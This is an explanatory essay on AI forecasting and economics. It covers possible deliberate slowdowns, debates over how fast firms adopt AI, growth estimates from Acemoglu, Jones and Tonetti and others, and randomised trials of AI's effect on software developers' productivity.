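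Many short timelines leave out the possibility that AI companies will deliberately slow down. Forecasters often extend a trend from years in which no leading company slowed down for long, and many expect competition to keep companies from doing so. Some also want to show what would happen if nobody intervenes, which is a reasonable forecast to make but differs from predicting what will actually happen. *AI 2027* includes an alternative ending in which the leading company slows down, but only after AI has taken over most of the research.

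Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 if nobody slows development, and a one-in-three chance of being delayed past that date by a slowdown. Her overall probability of AGI by 2030 is then 33%, and her median date is later than 2030. She could publish either the 50% or the 33% figure without changing her mind about the technology.

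## How fast people and firms take up new AI

Ana and Ben both expect AGI in 2032, but Ana thinks the economy will take three years to put it to use, and Ben thinks it will take thirty. The historical record supports Ben's estimate, since no earlier technology of comparable importance changed an economy nearly as fast as Ana expects. Ana has to show that AI is different enough for those precedents not to apply.

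### The case for decades

The best-known case for Ben's view is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Their forecast that the transformation will take decades doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. In September 2025 they published a guide to the essay in their newsletter of the same name, where they found it strange that interest had surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people. By their reasoning, neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should change how many people agree with them.

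*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, divides the path from a new method to its effects into four stages. It illustrates the stages with software and lists what slows each one.

| Stage | Example | What slows it | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas | Benchmarks |
| Products | AI code editors | A capable model may be too unreliable to use | Studies of how much the product helps |
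| Early adoption | Individuals build simple apps with AI | People need time to learn, and some uses need proof of safety | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Organisations, laws and norms have to change | Economic indicators |

Adaptation is the slowest stage. In his July 2026 keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan says adaptation takes decades and has not really begun, even in software engineering, where people took up AI agents early. He speculates that companies may eventually write most of their own software, which would leave little for software firms to do. Better models alone wouldn't bring about such a change.

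Proving that a system is safe takes time because it can do well in tests but badly in use. *Lab vs. Life*, a review of the essay, quotes its example of a tool that the company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

Some of the knowledge needed to improve AI also comes only from using it. The chess program AlphaZero needed about three hours of practice against itself to surpass every human player. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers had to put cars on real roads, collect data, improve the software and try again. Narayanan and Kapoor think that most valuable work is more like driving than chess. Much of what an organisation knows is a trade secret or was never written down, and learning about drugs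 or economic policy takes experiments on people, which societies rightly limit. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, slow adoption delays the development of more capable AI as well as the effects of existing AI.

This argument is strong for medicine and driving but much weaker for software, where AI companies can test code automatically and are the first to use their own products. *Lab vs. Life* also raises the possibility that skills AI learns from coding will carry over to other work, so that it needs less feedback from each new field. Current models' weakness at research judgement is some evidence against that, but far from conclusive.

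Narayanan and Kapoor describe the core of their thesis as almost tautological: AI brings benefits and harms when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it. Nearly everyone can accept that, but the claim that deployment takes decades needs its own evidence.

Their later writing keeps the claim but adds conditions. In the 2026 keynote, Narayanan calls the framework correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announce STABL, a research organisation that will study both self-improvement and the obstacles to AI's effects. They still expect slow human and organisational change to limit the pace more than AI's capabilities do, but they want people to treat obstacles as problems to solve. If clinical trials would delay AI-designed drugs, for example, they would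 ask whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing. Their forecast of "decades" is therefore partly a forecast about whether governments and firms will reform.

### Factories and electric motors

The usual precedent is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David examined in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882. According to *The Installation Trap*, electric motors supplied 5% of the mechanical power in factories in 1899, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. Yet growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity barely changed between 1899 and 1919, then averaged 5.3% a year over the following decade.

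A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove every machine through a shaft, belts and pulleys that ran through the building. At first, most owners just replaced the engine with an electric motor, which gained them little. The large gains came from giving each machine its own small motor. *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* summarizes David's argument that this let factories do without the heavy overhead shafts. Architects could design lighter, single-storey buildings, and managers could arrange machines in the order of the work.

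Narayanan estimates that working this out took 40 years, and he expects something similar for AI. Steam took even longer, according to the historian Nicholas Crafts, whose work is cited by the IMF (2025). He found that its productivity gains came only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine. One reason was that the industries using steam were at first a small part of the economy, so even rapid progress in them hardly affected overall productivity.

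The electrical case is weaker evidence about AI than it looks. Electric motors supplied only just over half of factory power in 1919, so part of the delay was the time it took to install them. The spread of motors and the redesign of factories both continued through the 1920s, and these figures can't separate their effects. David also stressed that owners had little reason to scrap a working steam-powered factory before it wore out. A firm that adopts AI usually has no building to replace, but its contracts, job descriptions and old computer systems can also last a long time.

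### Whether adoption has become faster

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, so it is a better guide to how long adoption usually takes than two or three famous cases. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. But countries adopted newer technologies much sooner than older ones, so a forecaster who applies the average to AI will probably overestimate how long adoption will take.

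However, an adoption lag measures only how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, and most people there may not use it much until long afterward. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Martí Mestieri, 2018) found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon technologies arrive, but falling further behind in how intensively they use them.

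Narayanan and Kapoor make the same distinction with the phrase "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but most of them may ignore it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day.

That example also supports the other side. When GPT-5 began to select a thinking model automatically for questions that needed one, use of such models rose dramatically. Most people had evidently needed only a product that chose the model for them, not new habits or a reorganised workplace. Some barriers to adoption are therefore just product faults, which AI companies can fix quickly.

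The two sides also disagree about whether AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. About 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% for personal computers after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a computer cost far more and that its owners may have used it for more hours, so by some measures AI may have spread more slowly. The point about hours is fair, but the one about price is less persuasive, because AI's low price is a real reason for it to spread faster and forecasters have no reason to correct for it.

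### Users, revenue, firms and hours

The figures people quote about AI adoption measure quite different things:

| Measure | Figures | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users | 100 million within about two months; 800 million a week by October 2025 | Anyone who uses it, for any purpose |
| AI company revenue | OpenAI: $6 billion a year in 2024, over $20 billion in 2025 | Money spent, however few people spend it |
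| American firms using AI | From 18% to 22% over eight months | Firms that report any recent use, large or small |
| American work hours | 4.1% in November 2024, 5.7% in August 2025 | Time that workers spend using generative AI |

People who think adoption is fast often cite a chart that compares ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in two months, with the early growth of Netflix, Spotify and several social networks. Narayanan and Kapoor call the chart irrelevant. Netflix began with a limited catalogue and a subscription fee, and a social network is of little use until one's friends join. Two months is also too short for anyone to have rearranged their work. Pokémon Go and Threads grew just as fast at first, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider Threads something of a failure.

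They add that ChatGPT took another year to go from 100 million users to 200 million. This comparison probably understates its growth, because the first figure was an outside estimate of monthly users and OpenAI's later figures counted weekly users. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025, so the number doubled three times in under two years.

Revenue has grown even faster. The OpenAI figures in the table come from *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026). *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July. Customers seldom pay that much for something they don't use. But $65 billion is about 0.05% of world output, and a few heavy users can account for a lot of it. If 100,000 programmers elsewhere spent as much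 on coding agents as the median OpenAI researcher (about $150,000 a year), they would provide $15 billion, almost a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, while making up fewer than one in a thousand American workers.

The US Census Bureau's survey of businesses shows slower uptake, partly because its headline figure gives a two-person plumbing firm the same weight as a national bank. Until late 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI to produce goods or services, and about one in ten said yes. It then began asking about use in any business function, including marketing and bookkeeping, and the share was nearly twice as high. A chart that joins the two series therefore shows a jump that comes from the change of question. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports a rise from 18% to 22%, using only answers to the new question.

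Hours of use are the best guide to how much work involves AI. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed American adults in August 2024 and found that 40% used generative AI, but only for 0.5–3.5% of all work hours. The table shows figures from their later surveys.

If the share of hours kept growing at that pace, it would double about every 19 months and reach half of all work hours around mid-2030. If the share of firms kept rising by six percentage points a year, it would pass half in early 2031. These dates are very rough, and such growth usually slows as it approaches a ceiling, but they still suggest that widespread *use* is more likely to take years than decades. They are much less informative about adaptation, since a firm can use AI every day to write emails and otherwise work as it did before.

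Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why adoption can feel faster than it is. In the 1990s, people had years to get used to the internet while computers became cheaper and connections improved. A new AI feature reaches everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use it, even if they nearly always decide not to. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but the growth in users and hours of use suggests a larger effect.

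### AI as a remote employee

The main reply to the historical argument is that a sufficiently capable AI agent would not need the workplace to change around it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness*, calls such an agent a "drop-in remote worker". Firms would give it an email account, access to the files and a manager, as they already do for new remote workers, and it would need nothing else. It would arrive over existing networks, and it could read the manuals, connect the old computer systems and train its colleagues. *Lab vs. Life* adds that firms that hesitated might lose customers to start-ups, or to companies willing to ignore the rules as Uber ignored taxi laws.

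Narayanan answers that factory owners also hoped for a drop-in replacement when they swapped their steam engines for electric motors, and that it didn't work. The comparison is seriously flawed because power was a small part of a factory's costs, so cheaper power alone could not save much, whereas wages are the largest cost in most offices. A firm that could replace half its staff with agents at a tenth of the price would gain enormously right away, even if it never reorganised. Reorganising might bring further gains, but AI could affect society before that happened.

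The weak point of the reply is that nobody has yet built such an agent. OpenAI's agents still need help with most of the company's longer research tasks, even though it is full of experts at using them, and they don't learn the job as a new employee would. A firm that uses such agents has to divide the work into suitable pieces, write down what its staff know from experience, and check the results. This is the slow adaptation that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. In a debate in *Asterisk* with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan said that a fairly general personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would significantly change his view. Coding agents come close to that for some programmers, but not for most other people.

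Aschenbrenner accepts that weaker systems take a lot of work to integrate. He concludes that firms may barely have begun to use them when the drop-in worker arrives, so the economic effect would come late and suddenly. Slow adoption of today's AI is therefore compatible with both views, and another year of modest Census Bureau adoption figures would not refute him.

Much of the dispute about adoption is therefore about what AI will be able to do. Ana and Ben could agree on the date of "AGI" only because they had different systems in mind. Ana may mean a system that can join a company and learn any desk job as well as a person, in which case she has already assumed that most of the reorganisation Ben expects won't be needed. Thirty years is a plausible guess if Ben imagines a brilliant system that needs careful instructions and constant checking.

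Even a perfect AI remote worker would take time to change some industries. A start-up staffed by AI agents that had 1% of the accountancy market and doubled its share every year would need between five and six years to reach half. Established firms might copy it sooner, but their customers, unions and regulators could slow them down. Narayanan and Kapoor have repeatedly found that AI speeds up parts of a job that were not holding it back, because earlier software had already made them fast. In a lawsuit, for instance, both sides can use AI to write more, but the judge still has to read it.

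### Law and liability

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better within five years. Eight years later, medical schools were still training them, the Ontario medical regulator CPSO notes in *Health care has been slow to adopt Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Narayanan's slides show the profession growing for decades to come. He doubts the growth is due to any particular ability at which radiologists still beat AI.

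Before a hospital could use AI to read scans with no radiologist, a regulator would have to approve the software for use without a doctor, which is much harder to justify than approving it as an aid. The hospital would need to test it on its own patients, given what happened with the sepsis tool. Someone would have to accept liability for missed tumours, which malpractice law now places mostly on the doctor. Licensing rules would have to let a machine sign the report, and health insurers would have to agree to pay for it. Any one of these requirements can stop the change, and a better model helps directly only with the testing.

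Doctors have nonetheless adopted AI where those rules don't get in the way. A majority told the American Medical Association that they used it, but for many this meant transcribing dictated notes. The share who used it to help with diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. (That is an old figure by the standards of AI, and the models have improved a great deal since.)

Law may not be the main reason AI hasn't replaced radiologists. Radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures, and hospitals may order more scans as scans become cheaper. Many early AI tools looked for only one or two conditions, so Hinton may have been too optimistic about the technology. Driverless cars are a clearer case of an obstacle other than the technology itself. Kapoor and colleagues mention continuing resistance to them even though they are safer than human drivers, which suggests that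 proof of safety is sometimes not enough to win acceptance.

Legal obstacles vary a great deal between occupations. Most American states allow only lawyers to own a law firm, for example, while anyone can start a marketing agency. These obstacles can also fall quickly when people want something badly enough. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines within a year of the start of the pandemic, although vaccines usually take about a decade. But air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks of keeping it. Taking up new AI within three years would be exceptionally fast for a regulated profession, but it is conceivable for work that anyone may do.

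The obstacles that slow AI adoption also do little to slow people who want to cause harm. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that attackers don't have to wait for an organisation to change. A criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital's computers needs no licence, insurance or retrained staff. The success of such attacks depends on how well people defend against them, and defenders often work in the same institutions that are slow to adopt AI.

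## How much capable AI would raise total output

Forecasts of how much AI will add to economic growth differ by a factor of hundreds. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) compares nine of them, including ones from Goldman Sachs, the OECD and Epoch AI. The lowest is about 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade, and the highest is about 30. Ten years of 30% growth would raise annual American output from about $31 trillion to about $430 trillion. That is less than a quadrillion, so the title must refer to the cumulative gap in American output through 2035.

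In one place the article greatly understates the disagreement between Daron Acemoglu and Anton Korinek. It calls the difference 25-fold, but it gets that number by dividing Korinek's 18% growth in a single year by Acemoglu's 0.71% gain over ten years. Acemoglu expects a gain of about 0.07 percentage points a year, while Korinek's scenario adds about 16 points to the usual 2%, which is more than 200 times as much. Even this comparison is a little unfair, because Acemoglu is predicting what will happen and Korinek is working out what would follow if AI replaced labour.

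Forecasts differ partly because economists disagree about how quickly firms will adopt AI. Goldman Sachs expects AI to add 1.5 points a year to productivity growth, while the OECD expects barely 0.5, mainly because its economists think regulation, licensing and liability will slow adoption more than Goldman Sachs does. A gain of 30 points a year would require AI to do most of the economy's work, including research and building more machines.

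### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu's estimate relies on Hulten's theorem, a result about small improvements. If a task becomes cheaper, the economy's productivity rises by the task's share of total costs times the proportion saved. For example, if bookkeeping makes up 1% of costs and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy becomes 0.1% more productive.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, needs three numbers to apply this to AI:

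- About 20% of work, weighted by wages, consists of tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. This comes from a 2023 study by researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania.
- Firms will find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of that work within ten years. This comes from an MIT study of computer vision.
- AI cuts the cost of those tasks by about 14.4%. Experiments with writing and customer support suggested a saving of 27% on labour, and labour makes up a little over half of the cost.

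Multiplying them gives the gain in total factor productivity (TFP) over ten years:

$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066$$

The estimated gain is 0.66%, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. The first draft, whose abstract appeared in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), put it at no more than 0.71%. Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% may be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Diagnosing a cough or choosing whom to hire depends much more on context, and it may take years to find out whether the decision was good. Lichtenberg reports a lower figure of roughly 0.55%, which allows for these harder tasks.

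Output should rise by more than TFP because higher productivity leads firms to invest. If capital grows in step with output and labour's exponent is 0.7, as in the standard formula, a TFP gain of 0.66% raises output by about 0.94% (0.66/0.7). Mustafa Suleyman's summary of Acemoglu's views gives a GDP gain of 1.5% over ten years, which allows for a larger investment boom but is still only 0.15 points a year.

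Acemoglu has given different reasons for expecting firms to automate only a quarter of the exposed work. In an interview reported in Business Today's *Don't be taken by the hype* (2025), he said that automating the rest wouldn't be profitable. In his recent essay, as Inc. Russia summarises it, he bases the figure on how fast electricity and computers spread. Both reasons could be right, but it would be a coincidence if they gave the same number, and neither is a measurement of how firms use language models. He calls the resulting 5% "no more than a guesstimate", according to Business Today's *AI won’t take your job anytime soon*.

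### Which number matters most

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used much the same calculation as Acemoglu but questioned some of his empirical choices. They estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times his estimate.

Data on AI use show where such a gap can come from. In November 2025, Anthropic estimated from 100,000 conversations that Claude cut the time needed for a typical task by about 80%. The table uses this estimate in Acemoglu's formula, holding labour's share of costs constant and varying the other inputs.

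| | Work exposed to AI | Share firms use AI for | Cost saving | TFP gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 20% | 23% | 14% | 0.07 points |
| Anthropic's time saving | 20% | 23% | 43% | 0.20 points |
| The same, with AI used wherever possible | 20% | 100% | 43% | 0.86 points |
| The same, with half of all work exposed | 50% | 100% | 43% | 2.1 points |

The larger saving roughly triples the estimate, and full adoption then more than quadruples the result. So the share of exposed work that firms hand over to AI matters slightly more than the time AI saves on each task. Anthropic itself estimated that labour productivity would grow 1.8 percentage points faster each year, assuming the whole economy adopted current models within ten years. That is equivalent to a little over 1 point of TFP growth, close to the third row.

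The 80% is probably too high for work in general. Claude itself estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and the estimate leaves out the time people spent checking and correcting the results. People also tend to bring Claude the tasks it does well. Acemoglu's experience with speech-recognition software shows how much checking can matter. He has dictated his writing since 1997, when he developed problems with his hands. The current version has a claimed accuracy of 99%, but the remaining 1% can change the meaning of a sentence, so he has to reread every letter.

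The last row of the table is the most important for long-range forecasts. Acemoglu's 20% describes what AI could do by about the end of the 2020s, and he partly accepts that better AI would change his estimate. According to Inc. Russia, he concedes that models have improved faster than he and other experts expected, but thinks few applications are both easy for firms to adopt and able to change how they produce things. Partridge asked him in *No need to run from the robots* whether progress in AI had changed his mind. Acemoglu answered that he would probably have to rewrite his estimates if someone built general AI, but he doubted that anyone would within five to ten years.

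His estimate is therefore a forecast for AI that remains limited to simple office work. It seems reasonable on that assumption, though it depends heavily on the 23% figure, which is weakly supported. The assumption that AI will stay this limited for a full decade seems doubtful, given the evidence that it can already do research-level mathematics and some multi-hour programming.

Verschuere and Cameron start from much higher shares. They estimate that AI can eventually automate about 12% of the work in construction, 68% in information, technology and finance, and 75% in customer service. Their model adds $1.5 trillion to American output within five years and $2 trillion in the longer run, or about 6% of current output. They treat these shares as ceilings that better AI won't raise, because what remains is physical work, work that regulations reserve for people, and work that depends on relationships.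 But better robots would raise the ceiling in construction, and legislatures can change regulations. (Both authors work for a trading firm that may hold positions in AI companies.)

Acemoglu's formula also counts only savings on tasks that people already do. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* starts from his list of four ways AI could raise productivity. Two of them, improving tasks that machines already perform and creating entirely new tasks, add little or nothing to his main figure. He also leaves out any large effect of AI on scientific discovery within the decade.

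The economists Joshua Gans, Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb have argued that the largest gains come from redesigning a whole system around AI, not from using it to make one step cheaper. For example, London taxi drivers had to memorise thousands of streets. Once navigation software automated that skill, almost anyone with a car could carry passengers. Multiplying taxi drivers' share of the economy by the saving per trip would have missed most of the effect. Acemoglu can fairly reply that his estimate covers only ten years, and redesigning systems has usually taken decades.

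### Why free software wouldn't make everyone rich

Hulten's theorem works well for small changes, but it can't be used to predict what happens if AI makes a fifth of the economy's work almost free. The effect on total output would then depend on how easily people can use more of the cheap tasks in place of the expensive ones. For example, a restaurant that gets its bookkeeping for free still needs more cooks to serve more dinners.

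Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which the relative use of two things changes when their relative price changes by 1%. If σ is 2 and one task's relative price halves, people use four times as much of it relative to the other and spend relatively more on it. If σ is 0.5, they use only 41% more, so they spend relatively less on it. When σ is below 1, the tasks that stay expensive, the economy's "weak links", take up a growing share of spending and hold back total output.

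Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build a model of economic growth around this idea. The arithmetic is simplest when σ is 0.5. Output *Y* then depends on the amounts of the various tasks, *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and so on, as follows:

$$\frac{1}{Y} = \frac{\alpha_1}{Y_1} + \frac{\alpha_2}{Y_2} + \dots$$

The constants α reflect how important each task is, and each term's share of the sum equals that task's share of spending. Suppose tasks that make up 20% of spending become free and unlimited. Their terms fall to zero, so 1/*Y* falls to 80% of its old value and output rises to 1/0.8, or 1.25, times its old value. In general, if the free tasks made up a share *s* of spending, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). This is the same formula as Amdahl's law, which gives the limit on how much AI can speed up research when people still do part of it.

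For other elasticities, the factor is $(1/(1-s))^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$. The table shows how many times its old level output would reach.

| Share of spending on tasks that become free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (all software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 5% | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.17 |
| 20% | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| 33% (half of all paid work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
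| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value. At that value, free and unlimited software would raise output by only about 1%. They use half of all paid work as a rough stand-in for everything a person can do remotely at a computer. If AI did that half for free, output would rise by less than a fifth. These are also one-off gains. A rise of 25% spread over ten years adds about 2.3 percentage points to annual growth, but only for those ten years unless AI takes over more tasks.

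The choice of elasticity matters a great deal. Studies of how easily firms can replace workers with machines mostly put it between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the figure for tasks should be lower still. They also note that the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though chips now hold 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If people could easily use computing in place of other things, that share should have risen.

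This is good evidence for an elasticity below 1, but it comes from an economy in which people still did much of the work. If half of all tasks cost nothing, firms would have a much stronger reason to rely less on the other half. For example, they might build houses from factory-made parts so that each house needed fewer hours of an electrician's work.

The table also assumes that the people AI replaces do no other work afterwards. If they moved to the remaining tasks, along with the equipment they had used, and did them as well as the people already there, the exponent would be 1/(1 − σ) instead. Automating half of all paid work would then raise output by 78%, not 19%. Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes time, so the true gain would probably lie between the two, and closer to 78% the longer people had to retrain. Unlike the table, Jones and Tonetti's full model lets workers concentrate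 on fewer tasks as machines take over the others.

### What weak links imply for growth

To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti first measured how much automation had contributed to it in the past. They estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, yet workers still received 58% of the income in 2023. The fifth of tasks still done by people therefore accounted for well over half of spending. We would expect this with weak links, and it means that a forecast that AI will do "90% of tasks" could refer to much less than 90% of the economy.

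Researchers found that automating a task brings little gain at first, because firms switch when a machine and a worker cost about the same. The gain comes later, because machines' productivity grows at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened.

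Jones and Tonetti got the shares of automated tasks by using ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. They call this measurement "heroic", and their results depend heavily on it. If automation actually proceeded at half the estimated pace, their minimum estimate of machines' advantage over people in business as a whole would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

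The model also lets AI automate research, so growth drives further growth. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% in 2030 and approaches 10% in 2040. Incomes then become infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks still require people. This faster scenario starts with 4.2% growth in 2020, about twice the usual US rate, so it is more useful for showing how growth could accelerate than for predicting when it will.

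Jones and Tonetti call their paper preliminary and warn that its numbers may change, and they evidently have. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quoted output 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion some time after 2100. A few months later, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reported 13% growth by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, compared with just under 10% in the March version. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, mainly from expecting automation sooner than Jones assumes.

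How much AI would raise output depends on whether some tasks will always need people. Jones and Tonetti suggest these could include looking after a confused patient with dementia through the night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. If such work permanently made up 5% of the economy and AI did everything else for free, output would rise to about 3.6 times its old level. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

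Some of these examples are more convincing than others as permanent limits. Rewiring a building is hard for today's robots, but it doesn't require a human. People watch professional sport because other people play it, so better robots wouldn't replace the players. Care and teaching seem to fall in between, since some families might prefer a patient machine to an exhausted nurse.

In the scenario that continues past trends, the economy follows almost the same path for 75 years whether people keep 3% of tasks forever or machines eventually do them all. Growth statistics may therefore not show for decades which outcome to expect.

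Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that growth won't speed up until AI has automated the vast majority of weak links, but that serious harm could come sooner. For example, someone who used AI to break into the financial system could do great damage by breaking just one link.

### If AI and machines could do every job

The highest forecasts come from models in which nothing has to wait for people. Machines then produce all output, including more machines. Suppose each dollar of machinery and other capital produces *B* dollars of output a year, people invest a share *i* of that output in more capital, and a share δ of the capital wears out. The growth rate is

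$$g = iB - \delta$$

With the rates Jones and Tonetti use for today's economy (an investment rate *i* of 20%, a depreciation rate δ of 5% and 40 cents of output per dollar of capital), an economy run entirely by machines would grow by 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year. Full automation therefore need not bring fast growth. To grow by 30% a year, the economy would have to produce $1.75 a year for each dollar of capital. This could happen if AI workers were cheap, for instance if $60,000 of chips, robots and other equipment produced $105,000 a year.

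Cheap AI workers alone would give fast growth at a steady rate. For growth to keep accelerating, *B* has to rise as well, and research can raise it. Twice as many workers with twice as much equipment produce roughly twice as much, but if some of the extra workers are researchers who discover better methods, output more than doubles. Economies don't grow explosively this way today because they can't quickly double the number of people, however much they spend. They could double the number of AI researchers, and the extra output from those researchers' discoveries would pay for still more of them.

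Erdil and Besiroglu consider this one of the main reasons to expect explosive growth from AI that can broadly replace human labour. In Epoch AI's GATE model, released in 2025, the same loop runs through spending on computing power. Companies invest in chips, more computing lets AI do a larger share of tasks, output rises, and investors put part of the gain into more chips. In an earlier survey of growth models, Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek found that the conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. Some of the models predict little change in growth and others infinite output in finite time.

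"Infinite output" sounds as though it must be imminent, but it describes the shape of a curve, not a date. Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula for the number of years until the curve becomes infinite:

$$t = \frac{1}{(\Phi - 1)\,g}$$

Here *g* is the initial growth rate and Φ measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. Growth explodes only if Φ exceeds 1. In their computer-industry scenario, Φ is 2.06 and *g* is 4.2%, which gives an explosion in about 23 years. Their full simulation takes nearly 40 years because weak links slow growth. If Φ were 1.2 and *g* were 3%, the explosion would take 167 years.

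No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so the loop must eventually stop. If energy use grew in proportion to output from today's level of about 20 terawatts, 35 years of growth at 30% would take it past all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. But ten years of such growth would need only about 14 times today's energy, which is physically possible. Construction would limit growth much sooner. Someone has to mine the copper, get planning permission and build the power stations and chip factories, and faster thinking shortens only some of those steps. Robots would also have to be good and cheap enough to do the physical work.

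Governments could also limit the loop, deliberately or by leaving existing rules in place. If the law requires a human signature on every medical diagnosis and building plan, people become a weak link again even though the machines don't need them. Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and found most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible, but that high confidence in it isn't justified. That seems about right for AI that can do every job, though it leaves open when, or whether, such AI will exist.

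### How much of the economy AI reaches

The mechanisms in these models are more alike than their results suggest. If AI did the 5% of work that Acemoglu expects it to take over, at no cost, output in the weak-link model would rise by only 2–5%. If AI did all of the 20% he considers exposed, output would rise by 10–25%. Jones and Tonetti's own model produces explosive growth once machines do everything. GATE also treats tasks as complements, so the tasks AI can't yet do hold back growth there as well.

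The forecasts differ mostly over how many tasks AI will reach, and how soon. Disagreement about the elasticity also matters, most of all when AI already does a large part of the work. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, who expects growth of 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, seems to picture AI that reaches much of the economy but leaves some hard-to-automate work to humans.

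The size of that remainder is extremely hard to forecast, and small differences in it can change output enormously. At an elasticity of 0.5, raising AI's share of the economy from 90% to 99% multiplies output by ten, as does raising it from zero to 90%. Two economists who agree that AI will take over at least 90% of the economy can therefore still differ tenfold on how much it will raise output.

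## What the economy and the labour market show so far

In a November 2026 essay, the commentator Richard Hanania wrote that those who predicted rapid AI progress had clearly been right, and that this made the lack of disruptive change even more puzzling. "Where is the growth? The job loss?" he asked. Researchers have found some effects, which are large for single tasks, much smaller for finished products and company earnings, and hard to detect in national statistics.

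### Trials with software developers

Programmers took up AI early and their software records what they do, so much of the best evidence is about them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR. Sixteen developers chose 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and each task was randomly assigned to be done with or without access to AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

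METR's range for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, uses a method for small samples and gets a range that just includes no slowdown. The trial is therefore fairly weak evidence that AI slowed these developers down, but much stronger evidence that they misjudged its effect, since both ranges are far from the 20% saving they estimated.

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, and 4% less for the 47 new ones. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates again include no effect. METR considers the results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speed-up. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and one developer finished none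 of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. Others refused to take part, though the cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have put them off. A forum post, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates a speed-up of about 20% after making a deliberately generous allowance for the missing tasks and people.

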